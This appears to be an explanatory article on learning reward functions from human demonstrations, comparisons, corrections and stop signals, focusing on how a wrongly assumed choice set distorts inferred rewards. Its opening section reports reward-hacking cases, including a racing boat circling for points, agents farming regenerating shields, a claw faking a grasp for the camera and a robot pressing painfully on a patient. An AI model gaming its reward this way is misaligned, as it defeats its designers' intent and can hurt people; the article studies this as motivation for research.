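# Learning rewards from human demonstrations compared with comparisons, ratings and corrections

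## Treating feedback as a choice

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses a person's feedback to infer what they want. The program, or learner, may steer a robot, play a game or write text. It learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives every trajectory a number, higher for the trajectories the person wants more. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as a robot arm's path from the sink to the cupboard or a language model's full response. The learner can then search for behaviour that scores well, usually by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with the reward as the score.

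People give feedback in several forms. In a demonstration, the person performs the task or guides the robot through it. In a comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. A rating is a number on a scale for a single trajectory, and praise or punishment is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a correction, the person changes the robot's behavior as it acts, for instance by pushing its arm away from a glass. A stop signal switches the robot off. Learning from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning and is among the most established of these methods.

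### Why not write the reward by hand

Engineers often write the reward function as code instead, and the results have a record of going wrong. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The same collection describes agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of those units have shields that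 grow back, so the agents learned to leave them alive and damage them again once the shields had recovered.

Rewarding only the final goal seldom works. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect that, but it happens so rarely that agents learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

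So designers write something in between, watch the resulting behaviour and adjust. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws on correspondence with researchers who had published papers on self-driving. Researchers behind eight publications described how they had arrived at their reward function, and all eight descriptions amounted to some form of trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts do this in a controlled study. The experts overfitted their reward functions, making them too specific to the set-up in front of them. They also tended to judge each action in each state on its own merits, although the algorithms maximise the total reward over time.

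Language models now write reward code too, often better than people do. This has made the search for a reward faster but hasn't settled what the search should aim for. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model proposes a reward, trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on it, looks at the result and revises. Of 67 policies learned for simulated humanoid robots, nine earned more than 75 percent of the reward under the benchmark's own reward function, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had also written the paper, so their judgments are weak evidence. But the paper also includes a hand-scripted robot that earns a comparable reward for walking while hopping along facing backwards, which is clearly unnatural even without raters. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch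 scored well while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Learning the reward from people removes the need to write it by hand, which is the step that keeps failing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this point and adds that the approach may need a lot of data. The learned reward can still be wrong. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2017 experiment in which people watched pairs of short video clips of a robot claw and picked the clip that looked closer to grasping an object. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. The people had answered honestly, but the learner treated their judgments of how the grasp looked from one camera as information about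 the grasp itself.

### Options, grounding and the choice rule

To draw conclusions from a person's feedback, a learner therefore needs an account of how the person produces it. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a single account for many kinds of feedback, in which the person chooses from a set of options and tends to choose those that lead to high reward. They call feedback that fits this description a reward-rational choice. To apply this account, the learner needs two things.

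The choice set, written C, is the set of options from which the learner assumes the person chose. In a comparison it is explicit, because both trajectories are on the screen. In a demonstration it is implicit, so the learner has to assume which paths the demonstrator could have taken. Jeon and colleagues like implicit sets because the learner can use the person's own search through far more options than could be displayed. They also call such sets "risky", since a learner that assumes the wrong set may infer a worse reward.

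The other is the grounding, written ψ. A reward function scores trajectories, but much feedback, such as the instruction "Do not go over the water" or switching the robot off, is not a trajectory and so has no reward of its own. The grounding maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories, so that the learner can compute its reward. If the option is already a trajectory, the grounding leaves it unchanged.

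Given both, the probability that a person with reward function r chooses option c follows this rule:

> P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing by the total over all the options gives an actual probability:

> P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

If the grounding gives a distribution instead of a single trajectory, the expected reward under that distribution replaces r(ψ(c)). The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0, the person picks at random. At β = 1, an option that is better by one unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming the person settles for an option that is good enough on average.

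The predicted choices depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the predictions don't change, and we can't learn the constant from this feedback, however much we collect.

The learner then runs the rule backwards. It starts with a prior, P(r), which is its belief about the reward function before the feedback, and updates by Bayes' rule:

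> P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

The learner raises its belief in reward functions that made the observed choice likely and lowers its belief in the others. The denominator of the choice rule changes with r, so it does not cancel in this update. A reward function gains little probability from scoring the chosen trajectory highly if it scores every alternative just as highly. The inference therefore depends on the choice set, and the same demonstration can support different conclusions if the learner assumes different alternatives.

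To combine several pieces of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities, each computed with its own choice set, grounding and β. This assumes that the pieces are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when a person chooses between types of feedback. If someone could have corrected the robot but switched it off instead, that choice also gives information about the reward. The full update is often intractable because the set of all trajectories is enormous, so researchers approximate it or use the single reward function that makes the feedback most likely.

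### Three routes to a door

A very small case shows the arithmetic. A robot has to cross a room to a door, and there is a rug in the way. It has three routes. The reward of a route is minus the number of steps, minus w for every rug cell it crosses:

> reward = −steps − w × rug cells

So w is the number of extra steps the person would accept to keep the robot off one cell of rug. The learner is given everything except w. It starts with equal probability on three values, 0, 1.5 and 4, and assumes β = 1.

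| Route | Steps | Rug cells | Reward if w = 0 | Reward if w = 1.5 | Reward if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −4 | −8.5 | −16 |
| B | 6 | 1 | −6 | −7.5 | −10 |
| C | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A is best for a person who does not care about the rug, C is best for someone who cares a lot, and B is the compromise.

Now the person demonstrates B. The learner takes the choice set to be {A, B, C}, and the grounding is the identity. For w = 1.5 the choice rule gives

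> P(B) = exp(−7.5) / (exp(−8.5) + exp(−7.5) + exp(−8)) ≈ 0.51

The same sum gives about 0.12 for both w = 0 and w = 4. Since the three values of w started out equally likely, the learner only has to rescale the three results so that they add up to 1. It then assigns probabilities of about 0.16 to w = 0, 0.68 to w = 1.5 and 0.16 to w = 4.

The values w = 0 and w = 4 end up almost equally likely because, under either one, the person passed over a route two units better than the one they chose (A if w = 0, C if w = 4). People sometimes do this at β = 1, so neither value is ruled out.

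Route B had the highest expected reward before the demonstration and still does, so the robot should do the same thing in this room. But the demonstration can change what it should do in other rooms. Suppose that in the next room the robot can cross four rug cells or take a detour of seven extra steps. Before the demonstration, the average value of w was 1.83, so the expected penalty for crossing the rug was 7.33 and the detour was better. Afterwards the average is 1.66 and the expected penalty is 6.66, so the robot should cross the rug. A robot that had only memorised route B could not use the demonstration to choose between these options.

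### When the person never errs

As β grows towards infinity, the chance that the person picks anything but a best option shrinks to nothing. A choice then stops being a matter of degree and becomes a set of inequalities on the reward:

> r(ψ(c)) ≥ r(ψ(c′)) for every option c′ in C

The reward functions that satisfy all of these constraints are the feasible rewards. In the example, B must be at least as good as A, which requires w to be at least 1, and at least as good as C, which requires w to be at most 2. Of the three candidates, only 1.5 meets both requirements, so one demonstration identifies it with certainty.

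Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this limit to put demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stop signals on a common footing. They assume a linear reward, one that is a weighted sum of measurable features such as steps and rug cells. Every one of the four kinds of feedback then reduces to inequalities of the same shape:

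> weights · (features of the preferred trajectory − features of the other) ≥ 0

Each inequality divides the space of possible weights along a plane and rules out the weights on one side. A comparison gives one inequality, while a demonstration gives one for every alternative in its choice set, though many of those may rule out no additional weights.

The inequalities are convenient, but they fail when a person's choices conflict. Suppose the person shows the robot route A on Monday and route C on Tuesday. Route A requires w to be at most 1 and route C requires it to be at least 2, so no value of w fits both. With β = 1, the learner can use both demonstrations. It multiplies their probabilities and assigns a probability of about 0.80 to w = 1.5, since a person who minds moderately about the rug might plausibly take either route. It assigns 0.19 to w = 0 and almost nothing to w = 4, because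 someone who minded that much would hardly ever take route A.

### The same recipe for other feedback

Jeon and colleagues worked through the existing literature and wrote down a choice set and a grounding for each kind of feedback they found. Five of them are these:

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
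| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every change the person could have made to the robot's position at that moment | The robot's own trajectory, bent smoothly to take in the change |
| Reward or punishment | {+1, −1} | +1: the trajectory the robot carried out. −1: the trajectory the person had expected |
| Stop signal | {off, do nothing} | Off: the robot's trajectory up to that moment, then standing still until time runs out. Do nothing: the trajectory it was going to carry out |

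The first two rows are fairly intuitive, but the stop signal is less so. A learner can infer something about rewards from it by recognising that the person could have left the robot alone. Pressing the switch is then a comparison between standing still and whatever the robot was about to do, with standing still preferred. In the entry for punishment, Jeon and colleagues do not treat −1 as a score, because studies found that people rewarded and punished a learner relative to what they had expected of it.

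Some of these entries are modelling decisions that another researcher could make differently, and Larian and colleagues do. They treat a correction as a plain choice between two trajectories, the robot's and the corrected one, and drop all the other pushes that the person might have given. They also break a demonstration into steps. At each state the person chooses among the available actions, and in place of r the rule uses Q, the total reward to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards:

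> P(trajectory) = product over its steps of exp(β · Q(state, action)) / Σ exp(β · Q(state, other action))

In this version, the demonstrator repeatedly chooses among a few moves, whereas in Jeon and colleagues' version they choose once among all complete paths. Both versions treat a demonstration as a reward-rational choice, but they can assign it different probabilities.

The researchers who proposed this approach acknowledge that they had to modify some earlier methods, including stop signals and punishment, to make them fit, and they do not expect every kind of feedback to fit. Others have continued to extend the list. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same two columns for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, where each option is a trajectory with a number attached.

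### Why demonstrations suit an experiment

Demonstrations are unusual in the table because their grounding is very simple but their choice set is huge and implicit. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied what happens to the inferred reward when the learner is wrong about the options the person had. The model covers many kinds of feedback, but they simulated demonstrations because these "have an implicit choice set and straightforward deterministic grounding". A deterministic grounding maps each option to exactly one trajectory, and for their demonstrations it is the identity.

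For their experiment, Freedman and colleagues needed a rich choice set that they could vary, so that the simulated person chose from one set while the learner assumed another. Everything else had to stay simple, so that any damage to the inferred reward came from this mismatch. Comparisons and corrections would have suited this purpose less well. In a comparison, the learner itself presents both options, so it has little room to be mistaken about them. A correction does have an implicit choice set, but interpreting it requires a guess about how a push at one moment should change the rest of the path, and a bad inference could come from either that guess or the assumed set. Freedman and colleagues left tests with other kinds of feedback to future work.

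An implicit choice set helps someone who wants to study errors in choice sets but is a drawback for someone who only wants to learn the right reward, so their sentence does not support the broader claim that demonstrations are the better kind of feedback. The evidence is divided on the separate question of whether demonstrations reveal more than other feedback. Larian and colleagues found that, with a budget of five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the feasible rewards more than comparisons, corrections or stop signals did. With unlimited feedback of a single kind, comparisons narrowed them down the most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations.

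## What a demonstrator could have done instead

When a person leads the robot along route B, the learner treats that one demonstration as many comparisons, one between B and each other path in the choice set. The choice rule assumes the person weighed all those paths, even though they said nothing about them and may never have thought of them.

The list of paths a demonstrator could have taken is usually enormous. A robot that takes 35 steps on a grid, each in one of eight directions, can make 8^35 different sequences of moves, or about 4 × 10^31. This is why a single demonstration can rule out so many reward functions, and why it matters so much which paths are on the list.

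Early methods applied the idea strictly. In 2000, Ng and Russell proposed looking for a reward under which the demonstrator outperforms any alternative policy by a margin, as the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Critics replied that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the learner's features always miss something the person cared about. The exponential choice rule handles noise better, but it still needs the alternatives to compute its denominator.

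Most researchers fill the set with everything the robot can do, as Jeon and colleagues did in 2020 and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* did in 2025. This is convenient because the robot's abilities are easy to list or simulate. But the choice rule requires the set of things the person could have done, which may be much smaller.

### Adding up the alternatives

Even if the learner has the right set, it has to compute the sum in the denominator separately for each reward function it considers.

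When there are only three routes, a reward-learning algorithm can list them all. Listing also works in small simulated worlds if the researcher first removes some of the options. In their experiments, Freedman and colleagues kept only the demonstrations that would be best under at least one candidate reward function. This shortens the sum over options, but it also changes the choice set by removing decent paths that are never the best.

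For larger problems the learner can draw a sample. In importance sampling, it draws M trajectories from some distribution q that is easy to draw from, and weights each one to make up for how often q produces it:

> Σ exp(β · r(ξ)) ≈ (1/M) × the total of exp(β · r(ξₘ)) / q(ξₘ) over the M sampled trajectories ξₘ

The accuracy of the estimate depends on q. Because the reward is exponentiated, a few high-reward trajectories make up most of the sum, and if q rarely produces them, the estimate will usually be too low. The demonstration then looks better relative to the alternatives than it was. Using a poor sampler has the unintended effect of leaving the best alternatives out of the choice set.

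Economists and transport researchers met this problem decades ago, because a commuter or a house-hunter also chooses from far more options than anyone can write down. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, sets out the solution that Daniel McFadden published in 1978. The researcher builds a small set S from the chosen option and a few others, and adds a correction to each term:

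> P(c | S) = exp(β · r(c) + ln π(S | c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′) + ln π(S | c′)), where the sum runs over the options c′ in S

Here π(S | c) is the probability that the researcher would have ended up with the set S if the person had chosen c. Suppose the person chooses from ten options, and the researcher keeps the chosen one and adds two of the other nine at random. There are 36 such pairs, so π is 1/36 whichever option in S the person chose, and the correction cancels. If the researcher prefers to add options that resemble the chosen one, π generally differs from option to option, and leaving it out biases the result. The method works because, under the exponential rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is in the set.

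A third approach avoids drawing alternatives at all. Jeon and colleagues cite methods that approximate the reward around the demonstration with a simple curve and then solve the sum exactly. The one-dimensional case shows how. Let the person be able to shift the path sideways by any amount δ, and suppose that near the demonstration the reward is roughly r + gδ − ½kδ², where g is the slope and k is how sharply the reward curves downwards. The sum becomes the area under a bell curve, and the probability density of the demonstration is

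> √(βk / 2π) · exp(−βg² / 2k)

This is large when g is near zero and k is big. The learner therefore favours reward functions that put the demonstration at the top of a sharp peak, where any small change would have made it worse. The calculation is quick and suits smooth arm movements, but it compares the demonstration only with small variations of it, not with a completely different route, such as one round the far side of the rug.

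The last approach is to go step by step, as Larian and colleagues do. On the grid above, this replaces 4 × 10^31 terms with 35 sums of eight terms each. But each term depends on Q, the action's long-run reward, and to compute Q the learner has to solve the whole planning problem for every candidate reward function.

Going step by step doesn't avoid the question of what the person could have done. The available moves are plain to see, but Q is calculated on the assumption that the person will act well afterwards, using any route that exists. If the first step towards a hidden shortcut has a high Q, the learner treats going another way as a worse choice, even if the person had no idea where that step led.

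### A route the person did not know

In another version of the rug example, the person minds the rug a great deal. Their true w is 4, and their best route is C, which avoids the rug completely. But C runs behind a cupboard, and they don't know the route exists. They choose between A and B, and demonstrate B, which crosses one rug cell instead of A's three.

The learner assumes that the demonstrator knew all three routes. The table compares the learner's conclusions with those it would have reached using only the routes the demonstrator actually knew. As before, both cases start from equal belief in the three values and use β = 1.

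| Value of w | P(B) with {A, B, C} | Belief after seeing B | P(B) with {A, B} | Belief after seeing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With the true set of options, the learner would have favoured the true value. With the assumed set, it gives that value a probability of only 0.16, because that set wrongly includes C, which someone who cared so much about the rug would surely have taken. The rest of the reasoning is sound.

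The mistake also affects the next room, where the robot can cross four rug cells or take a seven-step detour. With the wrong set, the learner crosses the rug, as before. With the right set, the average w would have been 2.75 and the robot would have taken the detour. Crossing reduces this person's reward by 16 and the detour reduces it by 7, so the wrong set loses them nine steps' worth of reward.

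More demonstrations make the learner's error worse. The person will show B nearly every time, and after three demonstrations of B, the learner's belief in w = 4 falls to about 0.01, while its belief in w = 1.5 rises to 0.98. With the right set, the same three demonstrations would raise the belief in w = 4 to 0.72.

Assuming that the person makes more mistakes doesn't help much either. A lower β makes the learner less sure of the wrong answer, but it mostly pulls the beliefs back towards their starting values of one-third each. Whatever β the learner uses, one demonstration with the set {A, B, C} never raises the belief in w = 4 above about 0.35. A model of random error can't represent a choice that was correct among only the routes the person knew.

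### Five ways to get the set wrong

Freedman and colleagues call this problem choice set misspecification and illustrate it with a supermarket that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap, has dull packaging and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The shopper was physically able to buy the cheap pack, but an option can drop out of someone's choice set just because they never noticed it.

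The learner can easily detect that its set is wrong if the person does something outside it, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe default behaviour. They studied the cases where the error can't be detected this way because the person's choice is in both sets. They sorted these cases by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person had access to the best option found in either set. The class begins with A if the person had access to that option, and with B if only the learner's set contains it. There is no B1, since a learner's set that lies wholly inside the person's can't contain an option that the person lacks.

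| Class | The learner's assumed set | Is the best option in the person's set? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the person's set | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | The person's set and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps with the person's set, each having options the other lacks | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | The person's set and more | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlaps with the person's set, each having options the other lacks | No | 2.059 |

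The numbers come from simulations in four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in the top left corner, the goal is at the bottom right, and some squares contain lava. The reward has weights for lava, for each time step and for reaching the goal. The learner knows that the goal weight is 2 and has to infer the other two from a single demonstration. For each class, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of sets in each world, with one set for the simulated person and one for the learner, which makes 24 cases. The simulated person always picked the best demonstration in their own set.

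Regret here means the true reward the robot earns after learning with the correct choice set, minus the true reward it earns after learning with the wrong one. The baseline is therefore a learner that also sees only one demonstration and may itself behave badly. Regret can be negative because a wrong set sometimes pushes the learner towards the true reward by luck.

The median regret was zero in every class, so most of the time the wrong set did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The classes differ because of their bad cases, above all in B3. The worst case there had a regret of 24.7, more than twelve times the reward for reaching the goal, and it accounts for about half of the class's total. With 24 cases and a spread this wide, B3's mean of 2.059 is a rough figure, and so is the ratio between B3 and B2. The way the inference works shows more clearly why B3 is dangerous.

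In B3 the demonstration can be the worst option in the learner's set. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the simulated person has only two poor paths to choose from and picks the one with slightly less lava. In the learner's set, that path is both the longest and the one with the most lava. The only reward function that explains the choice favors both length and lava, so the learner infers both weights with the wrong sign.

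A B2 learner is partly protected from this because its set also includes everything the person turned down. In the paper's B2 version of the same example, the set still includes the other poor path, which has more lava, so the learner correctly infers that the person dislikes lava. It gets only the time weight wrong. Its set contains shorter paths with the same amount of lava, so it infers that the person likes to take their time.

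The rug example shows the same thing on a small scale. If the learner assumes the set {B, C}, it wrongly includes route C, which the person doesn't know, and leaves out route A, which they rejected. It then compares B only with C. Choosing B over C means crossing a rug cell to save two steps, as someone who doesn't care about rugs would do. The belief in w = 4 drops to 0.07, compared with 0.54 under the true set {A, B}, and the belief in w = 0 rises to 0.54. Without A in the set, the learner loses the only evidence that the person avoids the rug.

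### When the errors cancel

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Write R(X, c) for the true reward that the robot earns after learning from feedback c with the assumed set X. If the person's set is X and the learner assumes Y, then

> regret(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

If the two sets are swapped, the person has Y and the learner assumes X. If the person would give the same feedback c from either set, the regret is now R(Y, c) − R(X, c), the original regret with the opposite sign. If the two situations are also equally likely, every harmful mistake is matched by an equally likely helpful one, so the expected regret is zero.

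Swapping the sets in an A1 case gives an A2 case. In both, the person has access to the best option and picks it, so the first condition holds. Swapping the sets in an A3 case gives another A3 case, and this class also averaged almost exactly zero. In the B classes the condition fails, because someone given the learner's set would have picked the better option it contains.

The theorem is correct, but its second condition rarely describes a real learner. Researchers who assume that the person could have demonstrated anything the robot can do will make the set too large far more often than too small, so the errors are not guaranteed to cancel. Freedman and colleagues also say that the random sets in the experiment are "not a realistic model" of what people consider.

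They therefore tried one more realistic case in a fifth gridworld. Its simulated person takes "goal" to mean the end of the journey and only considers paths that finish there. The learner treats the goal as just one feature among several, so it assumes the person could also have chosen a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. When the person demonstrates a long path that touches lava, the learner wrongly concludes that they turned down the lava-free one, which they never considered. The learner's regret is 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average. This is a single constructed example, but a programmer could easily make the assumption behind it without noticing.

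Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest from these results that it may be better to assume too large a set than too small a one, because a large assumed set makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the harmful class B3 less likely.

### The case for a small set

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider people, some of them elderly or disabled, who control an assistive robot arm with a joystick. One such person wants the arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the joystick is difficult to use and their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A learner that assumes they could have produced any trajectory, from a full cup to an empty one, infers from their choice of one of the messier options that they wanted to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey point out that this holds for any β above zero.

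Their theory assumes a person who never errs, so a demonstration either rules out a reward function or leaves it feasible. Adding options to the set can then only rule out more reward functions, and removing options can only let more back in. They derive two worst cases from this. If the learner's set is too large, it may contain something that the person would have preferred but couldn't do. The learner then rules out the true reward function and can become certain of a wrong one. If the set is too small, at worst it contains only the demonstration itself. Every reward function explains a choice from one option equally well, so the learner's prior doesn't change.

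Jonnavittula and Losey show that waiting to see what the person demonstrates is too slow a way to get a small set, because people who are trying to teach avoid showing their bad options. Their example has two possible trajectories, tilting the cup and turning it over completely. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and β = 5, the chance that the person turns the cup over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent. Similarly, the person with the rug knows route A but would take it only about once in 400 times.

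So the method makes up the missing alternatives. It takes each demonstration and generates versions of it that the person could presumably have produced with less skill or effort, in three ways:

- Noisy versions add small random deformations to the path, like those from pressing the joystick slightly the wrong way.
- Sparse versions stay close to the original path while using fewer and weaker joystick inputs.
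- Consistent versions also stay close to it but change the inputs as little as possible from one moment to the next.

The assumed set contains only the demonstrations and these variants. In the coffee example, the careless variants spill even more than the person did, so by comparison the demonstration looks like what it was, an attempt to keep the cup upright.

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested this on simulated people in four environments. In one, the person steers past lava but can see only a short distance. In another, the person guides three race cars through an obstacle course but can control only one at a time. Across different values of β, their learner recovered the true reward from these limited demonstrations, whereas a standard learner that assumed the person could choose from the full set became overconfident.

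They then ran a study with ten students at Virginia Tech, who used a two-axis joystick to control a robot arm with seven joints. In the first task, the students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, which required the arm to rotate, but the joystick controlled only its position. In the second, they had to stack a marker while the experimenters added noise to the arm's motion. The third was the coffee task, where moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The learner with generated alternatives came closer to the true reward weights and had lower regret than both the full-set learner and one that used only noisy variants. The students also rated it higher in a survey.

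Jonnavittula and Losey measure regret by comparing the robot's behaviour with the best possible behaviour under the true reward, so their regret can't be negative. Regret in Freedman and colleagues' simulations is a different quantity, so Jonnavittula and Losey's numbers can't be compared with the 0.228 or the 2.059.

### Too large or too small

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues looked at average regret over random sets, while Jonnavittula and Losey proved results about the worst case. More importantly, they studied different kinds of demonstrators. A larger set does almost no harm in class A2, where the person could reach the best option, but does some harm in B2, where they couldn't. In the user study, the experimenters designed all three tasks so that nobody could demonstrate what they wanted, so every participant belonged to a B class. The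 study is good evidence that a small set helps such people, but it didn't test whether a small set is any worse for people who can show exactly what they mean.

The evidence that a large set helps in A2 is also weak. Regret averages −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 cases, so the mean can't be distinguished from zero. Since A2 is the mirror image of A1, the two averages reflect the same finding.

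A set that is too small can also mislead the learner. The table for the rug covers this case too, if the person knows all three routes, has a true w of 1.5, and demonstrates B, while the learner assumes {A, B}. The learner gives a belief of 0.54 to w = 4 and only 0.40 to the true value. In the next room it takes the seven-step detour, although for this person crossing the rug would have been only as bad as walking six steps. The loss is one step, compared with nine when the assumed set is too large. Other numbers could shrink or reverse this gap, but a learner that assumes a small set doesn't conclude that the person rejected an option they never had.

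That protection is guaranteed only for a person who never errs. Their choice is the best option in their true set, so it is also the best in any smaller set that contains it, and the true reward function is never ruled out. The guarantee no longer holds once people make mistakes. Guevara warns choice modellers that estimating from a subset of the true options is not safe in general, and that the correction for how the subset was chosen cancels only under certain conditions. A learner that invents worse versions of the demonstration picks its subset very selectively and makes no correction. That may help to explain why Jonnavittula and Losey found that their settings needed tuning and might depend on the environment.

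The papers do contradict each other on one point. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that too large a set makes the learner overconfident. Freedman and colleagues measured the opposite for A1 and A2, where too large a set made the learner underconfident and too small a set made it overconfident. Allowing for human error can produce such a reversal. Suppose the only candidates for w are 0 and 4. After a demonstration of B, a learner with the set {A, B} has a belief of 0.89 in w = 4. Adding route C brings that belief back to about 0.50, because B is now a poor choice under either value. This could explain the contradiction, but Jonnavittula and Losey's simulated people also made errors, and the results still agreed with their proof. In practice, a learner's confidence is weak evidence of whether its choice set is too large or too small.

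Guevara's simulations give a sense of how much error can come from assuming too large a set of options, even with plenty of data. He simulated 1,000 consumers who each considered 10 options out of 100, and estimated how they traded one attribute off against another. With the true sets, the estimate was off by less than 1 percent. When he assumed that everyone had considered all 100 options, it was 32 percent too high, and it was too high in all 100 repetitions. The better options were more likely to be among the ten each consumer considered, so the full-set assumption is less wrong here than when a joystick blocks the best option outright.

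*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the general trade-off. A stronger assumption about the feedback leaves fewer feasible rewards, which reduces the uncertainty that the learner can measure. But it also risks a larger error from the assumption being wrong, which the learner can't measure. A large choice set is a strong assumption because it implies that the person considered and rejected every other option in it. This is usually false when the demonstrator has a joystick, an injury or an incomplete map, so the smaller set is the better default, although learning is slower. The full set is defensible for an expert who can move the robot any way they like.

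### Working out what the person could do

Inferring the set along with the reward would be better still. The obvious way is to put a prior on the set. Suppose the learner in the rug example thinks there is a 50% chance that the person knows route C. After seeing B, it gives w = 4 a probability of 0.43. This is less than the 0.54 it would reach with the true set, but the average w is high enough that the robot takes the detour in the next room, as it should.

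This works with two candidate sets, but n options have 2^n possible subsets. In 1977, the economist Charles Manski proposed treating the set as an unknown in this way, and Guevara notes that the calculation becomes intractable when there are many options, as in route choice.

Removing an alternative from the set always makes the demonstration more likely, so a learner that looks for the best-fitting set will end up with one that contains only the demonstration. And if the person never errs, someone with w = 1.5 who knows all three routes and someone with w = 4 who doesn't know C will both always show B, so no number of demonstrations in that room can tell them apart. Economists have responded by adding assumptions or by accepting a range of possible preferences instead of one answer. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) repeats a further warning from that literature that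 even someone who has worked out people's preferences may not be able to predict their choices if the sets remain unknown.

Guevara proposes using a person's past choices as the set. In his simulations, five past choices per person reduced the error from 32 percent to 4.6 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and forty reduced it to 0.8 percent. Guevara doesn't need the full set, so this doesn't contradict Jonnavittula and Losey's result that waiting for people to reveal their options takes too long. With five past choices, the assumed set most often contained three of the ten true options. The options people never chose mostly contributed little to the sum, and having 1,000 people made up for how little each one revealed. A robot with a single user would not have data from so many people. The method also assumes that the options stay the same between occasions.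 When Guevara let their attributes vary, the error with five past choices was 13 percent in the other direction, and it became negligible only at forty, by which time most people had chosen every option they had.

If the learner already knows what the demonstrator wants, it has the much easier problem of inferring which options the demonstrator had. If the learner had known that w was 4 but been undecided about whether the person knew route C, seeing them take B would have raised its belief that they didn't know C to 0.89. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots. A helper robot watches two others carry a beam. One has a fault, such as a joint that moves too slowly, and the helper has to work out what the fault is before taking over from the healthy partner. The helper knows the goal, but Ye and colleagues write that a demonstration shows "what the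 constrained robot did, but not what it could have done".

The solution is to look at both robots, because the healthy one compensates for the fault. For every listed fault (172 when two fixed arms carry the beam, and 2,665 in a simpler two-dimensional version), the helper predicts how the pair would behave together and scores the prediction against what it saw. It then coordinated nearly as well as a helper that had been told the fault. However, the robots were simulated and behaved according to the same model the helper used to interpret them, an advantage that an observer of a human will not have.

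Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, avoid inferring the set of actions the demonstrator could have taken. They consider people who know what they want but have to use a restrictive interface, such as a joystick that moves an arm along one axis at a time. The learner isn't told which actions the interface ruled out, so it ignores the demonstrated actions. It learns from the demonstrations only how close each state is to the goal, then searches for its own way of getting there. When a real robot arm had to pick up an object, the learned behaviour took 12 seconds, compared with 100 for copying the demonstrations.

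The method needs a clear goal state, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that any faster way to the goal is an improvement, which is true if the joystick caused the delay. But someone who walks round a rug also takes longer to reach the door, and this learner would probably treat the detour as another limitation and go straight across the rug.

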